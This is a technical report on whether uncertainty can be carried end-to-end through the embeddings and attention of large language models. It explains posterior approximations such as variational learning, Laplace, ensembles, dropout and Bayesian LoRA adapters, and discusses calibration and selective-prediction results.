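# Carrying uncertainty through the embeddings and attention of large language models: is an end-to-end Bayesian treatment feasible?

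## What does it mean to carry uncertainty through a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary run uses one fixed value for each weight, so each quantity computed between the text and the final probabilities also has a single value.

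No finite body of training text determines every weight in the network, so a Bayesian keeps a probability distribution over the weights, with more probability on values that fit the data, and measures how much the predictions vary across that distribution. Wide variation indicates that the training data provides little evidence for the answer. An ordinary run uses a single set of weights, so its output probabilities don't show this variation. For example, a model may give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each because the text allows both, or because training did not determine which is more likely.

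Carrying uncertainty through a language model means representing the intermediate values as distributions too, from the vectors that stand for words to the final choice, so that this difference is preserved to the end. How hard that is depends on how the model processes a token.

### The path of one token

Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, first splits the text into tokens. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of perhaps several thousand numbers stored in a table. The network also encodes word order, either by adding to these vectors or within the attention step. It computes the next-token probabilities from the final vector of the last token, "is", so we follow that token here.

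The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer starts with self-attention, which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, single out as the key innovation behind these systems. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A dot product between the query of token i and the key of token j gives a score:

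aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the division keeps the scores from growing with it. A softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(aᵢₘ)

The attention weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. The output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the queries and keys determine the weights and the values are the vectors being averaged. In a model that generates text, the sum covers only token i and the tokens before it. If "is" had a score of 2 against "Australia" and 0 against "capital", and no other token counted, the attention weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. A layer runs many of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs with one more matrix.

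The network adds the attention output to the vector that entered the attention step, instead of replacing that vector. This residual connection gives every layer's input a direct route to later layers. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, a nonlinear function acts on every entry, and another matrix shrinks the vector back to its original length. A second residual connection adds this output to the vector that entered the feed-forward layer. Normalisation, usually applied just before the attention and feed-forward steps, rescales the vector to a standard size. Like softmax, it divides by a quantity that depends on every entry, so uncertainty about one entry becomes uncertainty about all of them.

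After the last layer, a final matrix produces one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" should get a higher probability than "Sydney".

### Averaging over weights

Write w for all the weights together and D for the training data. Before training there is a prior distribution p(w). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the data, and the rescaled product is the posterior, p(w | D). To predict the next token y after a text x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

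p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that as data accumulate without limit, the posterior narrows around a single setting of the weights, and the uncertainty about them vanishes. They also note that nobody can compute the posterior exactly except for the simplest networks. The practical substitute is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N weight settings from an approximate posterior, runs the model with each, and averages the outputs.

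Averaging the weights first and running the model once would take far less computation. However, this mean network generally gives a different answer, because softmax and the other nonlinear steps do not commute with averaging. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the posterior contains two equally likely settings of the final matrix. The logits are equal under one setting, and the leading token's logit is 4.4 higher under the other. The leading token then has probability 0.50 or 0.99, which averages to 0.74. The mean network has a logit gap of 2.2 and gives the token a probability of 0.90, so it is overconfident by the Bayesian standard, and its output contains no sign of this.

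### Two kinds of uncertainty in one prediction

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted and remains however much the model learns. If a model splits its probability between two cities after "The capital of Australia is", that uncertainty is epistemic. Most of its uncertainty after "She ordered a cup of" is aleatoric, because people order both tea and coffee.

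The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and an even split between two tokens has entropy 0.69. The split runs as follows:

total = entropy of the averaged prediction

aleatoric = average of the entropies of the separate predictions

epistemic = total − aleatoric

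*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) is an early statement of this decomposition for Bayesian neural networks. It defines the epistemic part as the mutual information between the output and the weights, which is how much learning the true answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights on average. On a toy curve-fitting problem with 750 points and uneven noise, the epistemic part was high exactly where the data were sparse, but total entropy did not identify those regions.

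Small cases make the arithmetic plain. Each row below has two equally likely weight settings and two possible tokens.

| Predictions of the two settings | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

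The average is the same in every case, so any score computed from the averaged probabilities is too, even though the cases call for different responses. When one setting gives a token 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, more evidence could resolve the disagreement, so it makes sense to search for a document or ask an expert. When both settings give 0.5, they already agree, so learning more about the weights would not change the forecast.

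In the last row, the two settings disagree about which token is more likely, but the formula gives almost no epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism, that predictions which are diffuse but distinct get a low epistemic value even though they disagree. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information need not be largest under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial, as it nearly always is in ordinary prose. The paper recommends splitting the variance of each token's probability instead of the entropy. For the sharply opposed pair, this divides a total of 0.25 into 0.16 epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. For the mildly opposed pair, the epistemic part is still only 0.01, so the criticism about diffuse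 predictions also applies to this formula.

The number of samples also limits the epistemic part. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with N equally weighted settings, this part cannot exceed the logarithm of N, or of the number of possible outputs if that is smaller. Ten samples from a language model therefore cap it at 2.3 nats, although an even spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats. When all the samples are nearly certain of the same token and the total is close to zero, the arithmetic also forces the aleatoric part above the epistemic one. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of the total rose with N and fell as the networks grew, to roughly 20% for the largest. The paper does not attribute these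 results to the arithmetic alone, and a language model may have a thousand times as many weights. Still, a small epistemic value from a handful of samples is weak evidence that the posterior is narrow.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used somewhat loosely. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric for one class of models and epistemic for a richer one. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that work on language models often defines the two terms differently from the Bayesian literature. The Bayesian sense is the relevant one for propagation because it ties epistemic uncertainty to a distribution over weights, or over the values computed from them, that can be propagated through a network.

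### Calibration and ranking

Whatever form the uncertainty takes at the model's output, researchers mostly test it as a confidence score, with one number per answer. Such a score can be good in two separate ways.

A calibrated score matches the frequency of correct answers: of the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% are right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

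ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

If 60 answers have confidence 0.9 and 75% of them are right, and 40 answers have confidence 0.6 and 55% of them are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

A useful score ranks right answers above wrong ones. In selective prediction, a system uses this ranking to answer the questions at the top of the list and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the score threshold increases coverage and usually risk too. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes this trade-off, and a smaller area is better. Because a more accurate model has a lower curve whatever its ranking, many papers subtract the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would leave. With a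 perfect ranking, a model that is right 70% of the time could answer 70% of the questions without error. A more practical measure is coverage at a fixed risk, which is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate under a limit such as 5%. Some papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

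*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the simplest case of good calibration without useful ranking. A model that is right 30% of the time and attaches 30% confidence to every answer has an ECE near zero but cannot rank its answers. In a less artificial case, Grimbly tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and measured coverage, the share of questions each model could answer without exceeding its own error rate in English. Coverage was 7.6%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed about half. He then recalibrated the scores with a fitted curve, separately for each model and language. The ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage did not change.

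The fitted curve cannot change coverage, because it always rises. It therefore changes the values of the scores but not their order, and coverage depends only on the order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general argument in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, with a small exception for temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one constant and can reorder answers slightly.

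The opposite pattern also occurs. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models state in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Over 842 questions, stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how strongly accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The models were right only 28% of the time, and their stated confidence, once calibrated, clustered near that figure, so it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. This score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and it rewards both calibration and resolution.

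If a model's confidence were wrong only in scale, a fitted curve could correct it with almost no computation, and there would be little reason to change the network itself. Averaging over different weights can change how answers rank by confidence, which a fitted curve cannot do. Rabanser and Papernot saw this on a set of labelled images. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged, while averaging over five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. Their main experiments are on images, so a similar gain in language models is only plausible. A lower ECE alone is weak evidence that propagation improves uncertainty.

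Even a good ranking needs a threshold, and someone must choose it before new questions arrive. Grimbly acknowledges that he chose the threshold for his coverage figure in hindsight. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) instead tunes thresholds to a range of target error rates and reports how much the error rate on test questions differs from each target.

### What "end-to-end" requires

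An end-to-end treatment needs a defensible source for its uncertainty, and it has to carry that uncertainty through every layer, including the choice of where to attend, and into the decision.

The source of the spread matters because perturbing the numbers in any network produces a spread of outputs. The spread measures epistemic uncertainty only if it is narrow where training data were plentiful and wide where they were scarce. A posterior over weights has this property by construction, to the extent that the approximation is sound. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, instead keep the weights fixed and put the distribution on activations, the outputs of the nonlinear functions inside the layers. They record the values that training inputs produce just before those functions, and the variance grows as a new input's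 values move away from the recorded ones. This is also a principled source, though it measures how unfamiliar the input is rather than how much plausible weights disagree.

Monte Carlo sampling from a posterior over all the weights meets the condition on layers automatically. Each sampled set of weights produces its own queries and keys, and therefore its own attention pattern, and the effects of these differences carry through to the output. However, each sample requires a full run of the model. To get the same result from one run, a method has to calculate how uncertainty in the queries and keys affects the attention weights. If it lets only the values vary, it assumes that the model attends to the right words. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty that is attached to a finished prediction and uncertainty that alters attention while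 the prediction is forming. The paper covers text classifiers and leaves generative models to future work.

The spread has to be able to change the system's decision about which answer to give, or whether to give one. A method that tracks a variance through fifty layers and then picks a token from the mean logits wastes that computation. The posterior predictive average is sometimes not enough either. It is (0.5, 0.5) both for the opposed settings and for the settings that agree on a toss-up, so a system that should look something up in the first case and accept the ambiguity in the second needs the epistemic part as well as the average.

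A few months earlier, the same lead author and colleagues had written in *MedBayes-Lite*, a paper on clinical language models, that existing approaches fell short of a full Bayesian treatment from embeddings through attention to the decision (Hossain, Nipu et al., 2025). They called a comprehensive but lightweight framework for such a treatment an open challenge.

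## Can a posterior over a large model's weights be obtained?

An end-to-end Bayesian treatment requires a posterior over the weights, but the exact posterior is infeasible to compute for a large language model. Researchers approximate it with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, and for models with billions of weights they typically fix all but a small fraction of them. How well the approximation captures epistemic uncertainty depends on which weights it treats as uncertain and which data determine their spread.

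### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The rescaling step in Bayes' rule requires integrating over all possible settings of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the integral has 7 billion dimensions, and evaluating the integrand at a single point takes a pass through the whole training set.

Assuming that the posterior is Gaussian removes the integral but creates a storage problem. The mean has 7 billion entries, and the trained weights are a reasonable approximation of it. The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or (7 × 10⁹)² = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ in total. The matrix is symmetric, so only about half of the entries must be stored, but at two bytes each they still take up about 49 million terabytes.

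A Gaussian is also the wrong shape for the posterior. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, and rearranging its two matrices to match, doesn't change the function the network computes, so the posterior has an enormous number of equivalent peaks. Leaving these out does no harm, because the networks at those peaks all make the same predictions. Other peaks may belong to networks that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on other inputs, and a Gaussian around one trained solution misses them.

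### A mean and a variance for every weight

The simplest way to shrink the covariance matrix is to keep only its diagonal, which holds the variance of each weight, and ignore all correlations between weights. This mean-field approximation needs 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights, a mean and a variance for each weight.

Leaving out the correlations between weights can make the approximate posterior far too narrow. Suppose a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights. The data then determine the sum but not the difference, so the posterior is a long, thin ridge. If its variance is 0.01 across the ridge and 1 along it, each weight taken alone has a variance of about 0.5. The mean-field Gaussian fitted by variational learning gives each weight a variance of only 0.02, because a wider one would put probability on sums that the data rule out. Transformers have ridges of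 this kind because, in the standard design, doubling a query matrix and halving the matching key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged.

Variational learning finds the approximation, q, by minimising

N · (average loss under weights drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

Here N is the number of training examples. The loss term pulls q towards weights that fit the data. The KL divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior, keeps q from collapsing to a single point.

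Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Layers*, applied this to a translation transformer with 2.8 billion weights. They put distributions on the attention projections and the feed-forward layers. Storing a mean and standard deviation for each weight brought the model to over 5 billion parameters, which they trained on 512 cores of Google's AI chips. They report state-of-the-art perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better) and a higher predictive variance than the ordinary model's. They suggest the higher variance may reflect the small size of the dataset relative to the model. They give no calibration figures, so the paper doesn't establish whether the higher variance is more accurate. In 2021, Xue and colleagues applied Bayesian transformer language models to speech recognition.

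Training such models remained expensive and delicate. The IVON optimiser (Improved Variational Online Newton) made it much more practical, as Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. At each training step, IVON draws a set of weights w from the current Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation σ for each weight, and computes the gradient g of the loss there. It then estimates the curvature for each weight as

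ĥ = g · (w − m) / σ²

To see why this works, take a loss of ½c(w − m)², whose curvature is c. The gradient is c(w − m), so the estimate is c(w − m)²/σ², which averages to c over the random draws. IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates, uses it to scale the update of the mean, and sets

σ = 1 / √(N(h + δ))

where δ is a small constant that plays the part of the prior. With 10,000 examples and h + δ = 0.01, σ is 0.1, and four times as much data would halve it. The ordinary optimiser AdamW already stores a running average of squared gradients for each weight, so IVON needs little extra machinery.

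Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2-style models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. The smallest, with 125 million weights, reached a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 18.1 for AdamW. The models with 355 and 773 million weights reached 14.1 and 12.6, each 0.4 lower than with AdamW. Averaging predictions over more than eight posterior samples lowered perplexity further. Shen and colleagues say their method needs nearly the same compute as AdamW, but their runs of the two smaller models took 23% and 19% longer, which they attribute to the extra sampling and unoptimised code.

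Lower perplexity shows that the variational objective doesn't harm a language model, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the posterior, which Shen and colleagues test mostly on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, averaging over 64 samples gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022, against 0.035 for the mean network and 0.066 for AdamW. An earlier version of IVON also won a 2021 competition that compared each entry's predictions with those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised chips. The winning entry combined several separately trained Gaussians, so it covered more than one peak of the posterior.

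### Reading the spread off the curvature

The Laplace approximation needs no special training. It places a Gaussian at the trained weights and takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss there:

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss, I is the identity matrix and σ₀² is the prior variance. The posterior variance is small where a small change to the weights raises the loss sharply, because the data have determined the weights well there, and it stays near σ₀² where the loss is flat.

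The curvature matrix H is as large as the full covariance, so practical versions approximate it too. The usual choice, Kronecker factoring (KFAC), ignores curvature between layers and builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. Unlike a diagonal approximation, the factors keep some of the correlations between weights within a layer.

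Weights sampled from a Laplace posterior can fall so far from the trained weights that the quadratic approximation to the loss no longer holds, and the network's predictions then deteriorate. Many implementations therefore linearize the network around the trained weights. This makes the logits Gaussian with covariance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights and J holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every uncertain weight. The linearization accounts for the effect of uncertain queries and keys on attention, but only to first order. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* that the size of J is the number of uncertain weights times the vocabulary size. With 4.5 million uncertain weights and 32,000 tokens, J has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ entries for a single next-token prediction. Tests on multiple-choice questions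 avoid this problem because they need only a few logits.

Another way to save memory is to make only some of the weights uncertain. Kampen, Als and Andersen (2024), in *Towards Scalable Bayesian Transformers*, studied how to choose these weights in transformers for language tasks. They used the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through near its end. Choosing weights by their norm was promising for small subsets, but choosing at random did better for larger ones. This suggests that a weight's size is at best a rough guide to how much its uncertainty matters. They also proposed a sparse form of Kronecker factoring that keeps only the parts of each layer with large weights, and it retained performance with far fewer uncertain weights.

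### Keeping a few directions

Instead of choosing individual weights, one can choose directions in the space of all weights, where moving along one direction changes many weights together. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep the directions in which the average loss curves most steeply. They write a set of weights as

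θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the trained network, the d columns of P are the chosen directions, and z holds d random numbers. The posterior variance along direction j then has a closed form:

σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λⱼ is the curvature of the average loss along that direction, σ₀² is again the prior variance, and β determines how much the data count relative to the prior.

Edeling and Coveney find the directions with the Lanczos algorithm, which multiplies the curvature matrix by one vector at a time without forming the matrix. Each product takes a forward and a backward pass over the data. The algorithm stores d + 10 vectors as long as the weight vector, so three directions in a 7-billion-weight model would need about 364 gigabytes in single precision, which is a lot of memory but obtainable. Edeling and Coveney set σ₀² from the data by an empirical Bayes rule. For the regression problems,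 they increase d until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out calibration set.

They mainly compare two choices of β. The standard Bayesian posterior uses the summed loss, which gives β = N/σ² for regression with N examples and noise variance σ². Their alternative uses the mean loss, with β = 1/σ². If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 and prior variance 1 has a variance of about 0.01 under the mean loss, regardless of the number of examples. Under the summed loss, its variance is 0.0002 with 50 examples and 0.00001 with 1,000.

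The first test fitted a network of 2,701 weights to a wavy curve with known noise. With 50 training points, mean-loss scaling reached the target coverage with 2 directions and standard scaling with 31. With 1,000 points, the mean-loss result hardly changed, but standard scaling needed 43 directions and its average prediction became visibly worse. Standard scaling made the posterior so narrow along the leading directions that only directions of weak curvature could widen the intervals. Large random steps along those directions took the network outside the region where the Gaussian approximation holds.

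The second test used a network of about a million weights to predict the strength of 1,030 concrete mixtures. Mean-loss scaling reached 90% coverage with 3 directions, while standard scaling reached only about 60% with 50 directions, the maximum allowed. Results were similar when the network was replaced by its tangent approximation. Mean-loss scaling then needed 4 directions, and standard scaling again failed to reach 90%.

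These results are weaker evidence against the standard posterior than they appear, because the test favours the alternative. The intervals include only the spread from the weights, while the calibration points also contain observation noise. A correct posterior over the weights should narrow as data accumulate, so its intervals should then fail to cover noisy observations unless one adds the noise back.

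A short calculation supports this reading. In the tangent approximation, direction j contributes σⱼ²λⱼ to the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs. When the data outweigh the prior, this is about σ² under mean-loss scaling and σ²/N under standard scaling, so d directions give totals of about dσ² and dσ²/N. Two or three directions therefore give mean-loss intervals roughly as wide as the noise, for any network. For the standard posterior with 50 directions, the formula predicts that intervals of two standard deviations will cover about 84% of noisy points when N is 100 and 35% when N is 1,000. Edeling and Coveney measured about 75% and 40% with the tangent version.

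In this report's terms, mean-loss scaling makes uncertainty about the weights behave like aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as examples accumulate, but this scaling gives the whole dataset only as much influence as one average observation, so the posterior's spread doesn't shrink. Edeling and Coveney say that the two scalings define different posteriors and that a standard Bayesian posterior should contract with more data. Their intervals may still be useful as error bars for a regression model.

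The method sets the variance of the other directions to zero. These are the flat directions, which have the largest variance in the full Laplace posterior because the training data constrain them least. Edeling and Coveney drop them because they are so numerous that together they often make the intervals far too wide. But a direction that is flat on the training data may matter on an unfamiliar input, where epistemic uncertainty is most useful.

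The paper's last experiment is the closest to a language model. It uses a three-layer LSTM, an older recurrent design without attention, to generate molecules as strings of characters, one token at a time, from a vocabulary of 34. The network has about 1.6 million weights and was trained on 1.25 million strings. Edeling and Coveney estimated the curvature from 2,000 of those strings, generated 10,000 molecules under each setting, and counted how many were chemically valid.

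| Directions | Trained network | Standard scaling | Mean-loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,692 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
| 2 | 8,692 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,692 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

Standard scaling changed almost nothing. Mean-loss scaling with three directions roughly halved the number of valid molecules, and the generator began to produce overlong strings and implausible, carbon-rich compounds. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a disturbance can build up along the string, which can't happen with a single regression output. Edeling and Coveney present this as a study of sensitivity. The trained network was already reasonably calibrated for single tokens, and they did not expect the posterior to improve it. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026), a sympathetic account by a co-author of Coveney's, also notes that nobody has yet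 shown the method detecting hallucinations in a chatbot.

Related methods find their directions from the gradients of the model's output and run out of memory sooner because they store many gradients at once. In *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026) found that the usual construction ran out of memory above about 30 million weights. They reached 500 million by assigning each weight at random to one of a few hundred groups and storing one number per group. All their neural networks had a single hidden layer, so the result shows that the method saves memory but not how it behaves in a deep transformer.

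### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks trained from different random starting points, and needs no formula for the posterior. Because the networks can settle on different peaks of the posterior, an ensemble can include alternatives that a single Gaussian misses. In Shen and colleagues' comparison of small image classifiers, an ensemble of five networks was right 93.6% of the time, against 92.7% for IVON, and assigned higher probability to the correct labels.

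An ensemble's members are not, in general, samples from the posterior, although Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) say that in principle they are in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark discussed further below. Ordinary linear regression is a counterexample. Its loss has a single minimum, so every member reaches the same weights, even though the posterior has some spread when data are limited. Members differ only because of their random starting weights and the order of the training data, and these differences need not match the variation in the posterior. Training several large language models from scratch would also repeat the most expensive step in building one.

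Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it uses one trained network. Dropout randomly deletes some activations at each training step, and this method keeps deleting them at test time and averages several passes. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that training with dropout amounts to approximate variational inference, with the random deletions defining the approximate posterior q. Samplawski and colleagues describe the method the same way. Shen and colleagues accept that it has a variational interpretation but don't count it as variational learning proper, because it doesn't directly optimise the variational objective.

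In practice, someone chooses the deletion rate, and a fixed rate lacks the direct link between data and spread that makes a posterior informative about ignorance. If dropout deletes an activation with probability 0.1 and rescales the survivors to compensate, a weight w attached to it has an effective variance of 0.11w². That variance is the same after a hundred training examples as after a billion, unless w changes or someone retunes the rate, whereas IVON's σ falls as N grows. If the model was trained without dropout, even the variational argument no longer applies, and deleting activations at test time only measures sensitivity to a disturbance.

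Dropout can still work well in practice. It reached an ECE of 0.008 on Shen and colleagues' small image classifiers, the same as IVON, compared with 0.040 for ordinary training. Its results with fine-tuned language models are much less encouraging in the comparison below.

### Posteriors over low-rank adapters

For models with billions of weights, most recent work puts the posterior on a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves a pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction:

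W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, A might have 8 rows and B 8 columns, giving 65,536 new weights instead of 16.8 million. In one typical set-up for Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the adapter has 4.48 million weights in total. A full covariance matrix over these weights would still have 2 × 10¹³ entries, so adapter methods also need the simplifications described above.

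Laplace-LoRA fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around a finished adapter and predicts with the tangent model. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during fine-tuning and leaves B fixed at a single value. IVON-LoRA, the method of Cong and colleagues, uses IVON to learn both for A and B. ScalaBL inserts a short random vector s between the two matrices,

W = W₀ + B · diag(s) · A

so an adapter of rank 8 needs only 8 variances for each matrix it modifies. TFB adds noise to a finished adapter, with one noise scale for the whole model, and searches for the largest scale that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a tolerance. That is a long way from Bayes' rule, since the data determine only one number and do so through a tolerance that someone has to choose.

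*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate successor, generates A and B from small random matrices whose distribution can be non-Gaussian. This adds 0.42 million parameters and about 23% to the training time. Earlier Bayesian adapters fix their capacity in advance, so *BaRA* (2026) also makes the adapter's rank depend on the input.

Lin and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-2-7B with six sets of commonsense and reading questions. The table gives the ECE for each, where lower is better.

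| Method | WinoGrande-S | ARC-C | ARC-E | WinoGrande-M | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.308 | 0.261 | 0.089 | 0.249 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.295 | 0.256 | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| BLoB | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
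| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.021 |

Fine-tuning on these small datasets leaves an ordinary adapter badly overconfident, and dropout barely helps. The Bayesian methods remove most of the calibration error. Lin and colleagues emphasise a reduction of up to 84%, measured against the ordinary adapter on WinoGrande-S. Temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, removes more than half of that error, and it beats every Bayesian method in the table on ARC-C. Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on two of the six tasks.

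The largest models in the study were tested on competition-style mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, Bayesian-LoRA cut the ECE from 0.122 to 0.058 and raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.1%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.107. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token, the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.063 with no loss of accuracy. Adapter posteriors are therefore practical at these sizes.

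Some of the improvement doesn't come from averaging over a posterior. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same six tasks and tested each method with ten posterior samples and with the mean network alone.

| Method | Accuracy, mean network | ECE, mean network | Accuracy, ten samples | ECE, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | – | – |
| BLoB | 80.1% | 0.109 | 78.4% | 0.054 |
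| IVON-LoRA | 80.8% | 0.133 | 80.7% | 0.101 |

For both methods, the mean network gave around 60% of the reduction in ECE, even though it carries no weight uncertainty to the output. Training with noise in the weights had made the model less overconfident. The rest of the reduction came from sampling, which lowered BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points. A fair test of propagation should therefore use the mean network of the same Bayesian model as its baseline, because a comparison with an ordinary adapter mixes the effects of training and sampling.

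After training, IVON-LoRA also sets the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance to zero, which removes the posterior over the most uncertain weights. Without this step, its results on school mathematics problems were much worse, and Cong and colleagues suggest that samples of very uncertain weights can disrupt the model.

Calibration can improve without changing the ranking of answers, so lower calibration error need not improve selective prediction, although Lin and colleagues argue that theirs will. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*. Variational learning made selective answering more reliable in models that answer questions about images, particularly when the tolerated error rate was 1% or less. A single posterior sample often gave more reliable answers than a model trained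 with AdamW. A selection rule that took the variance of the predictions into account did better than one that used only their average, so the variance contained information that averaging had lost.

Samplawski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights and related models that also take images. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size. On WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary adapters when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. A posterior should behave this way, because it narrows with more data, and averaging over it then changes the predictions less.

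The Bayesian methods showed their clearest gains when their uncertainty estimates were used to decide what to do next. In one experiment, the model repeatedly selected ten new examples to be labelled and was then trained again. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA assigned higher probability to the correct answers on test questions than the ordinary adapters did, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly because the training sets were small.

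All these adapter methods calculate their posterior from the fine-tuning data alone and treat the pretrained weights as known. Consider a model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia after pretraining and is then fine-tuned on questions about medicine. Every sampled adapter is added to the same mistaken weights. The answer may change a little from sample to sample, but the size of the change depends on how tightly the medical questions constrained the adapter, not on how often the pretraining text mentioned Canberra. Samplawski and colleagues say that an adapter posterior captures uncertainty in the full weight space. This is true in that each sample alters the full matrix W, but the posterior covers only the alterations that the fine-tuning data leave open.

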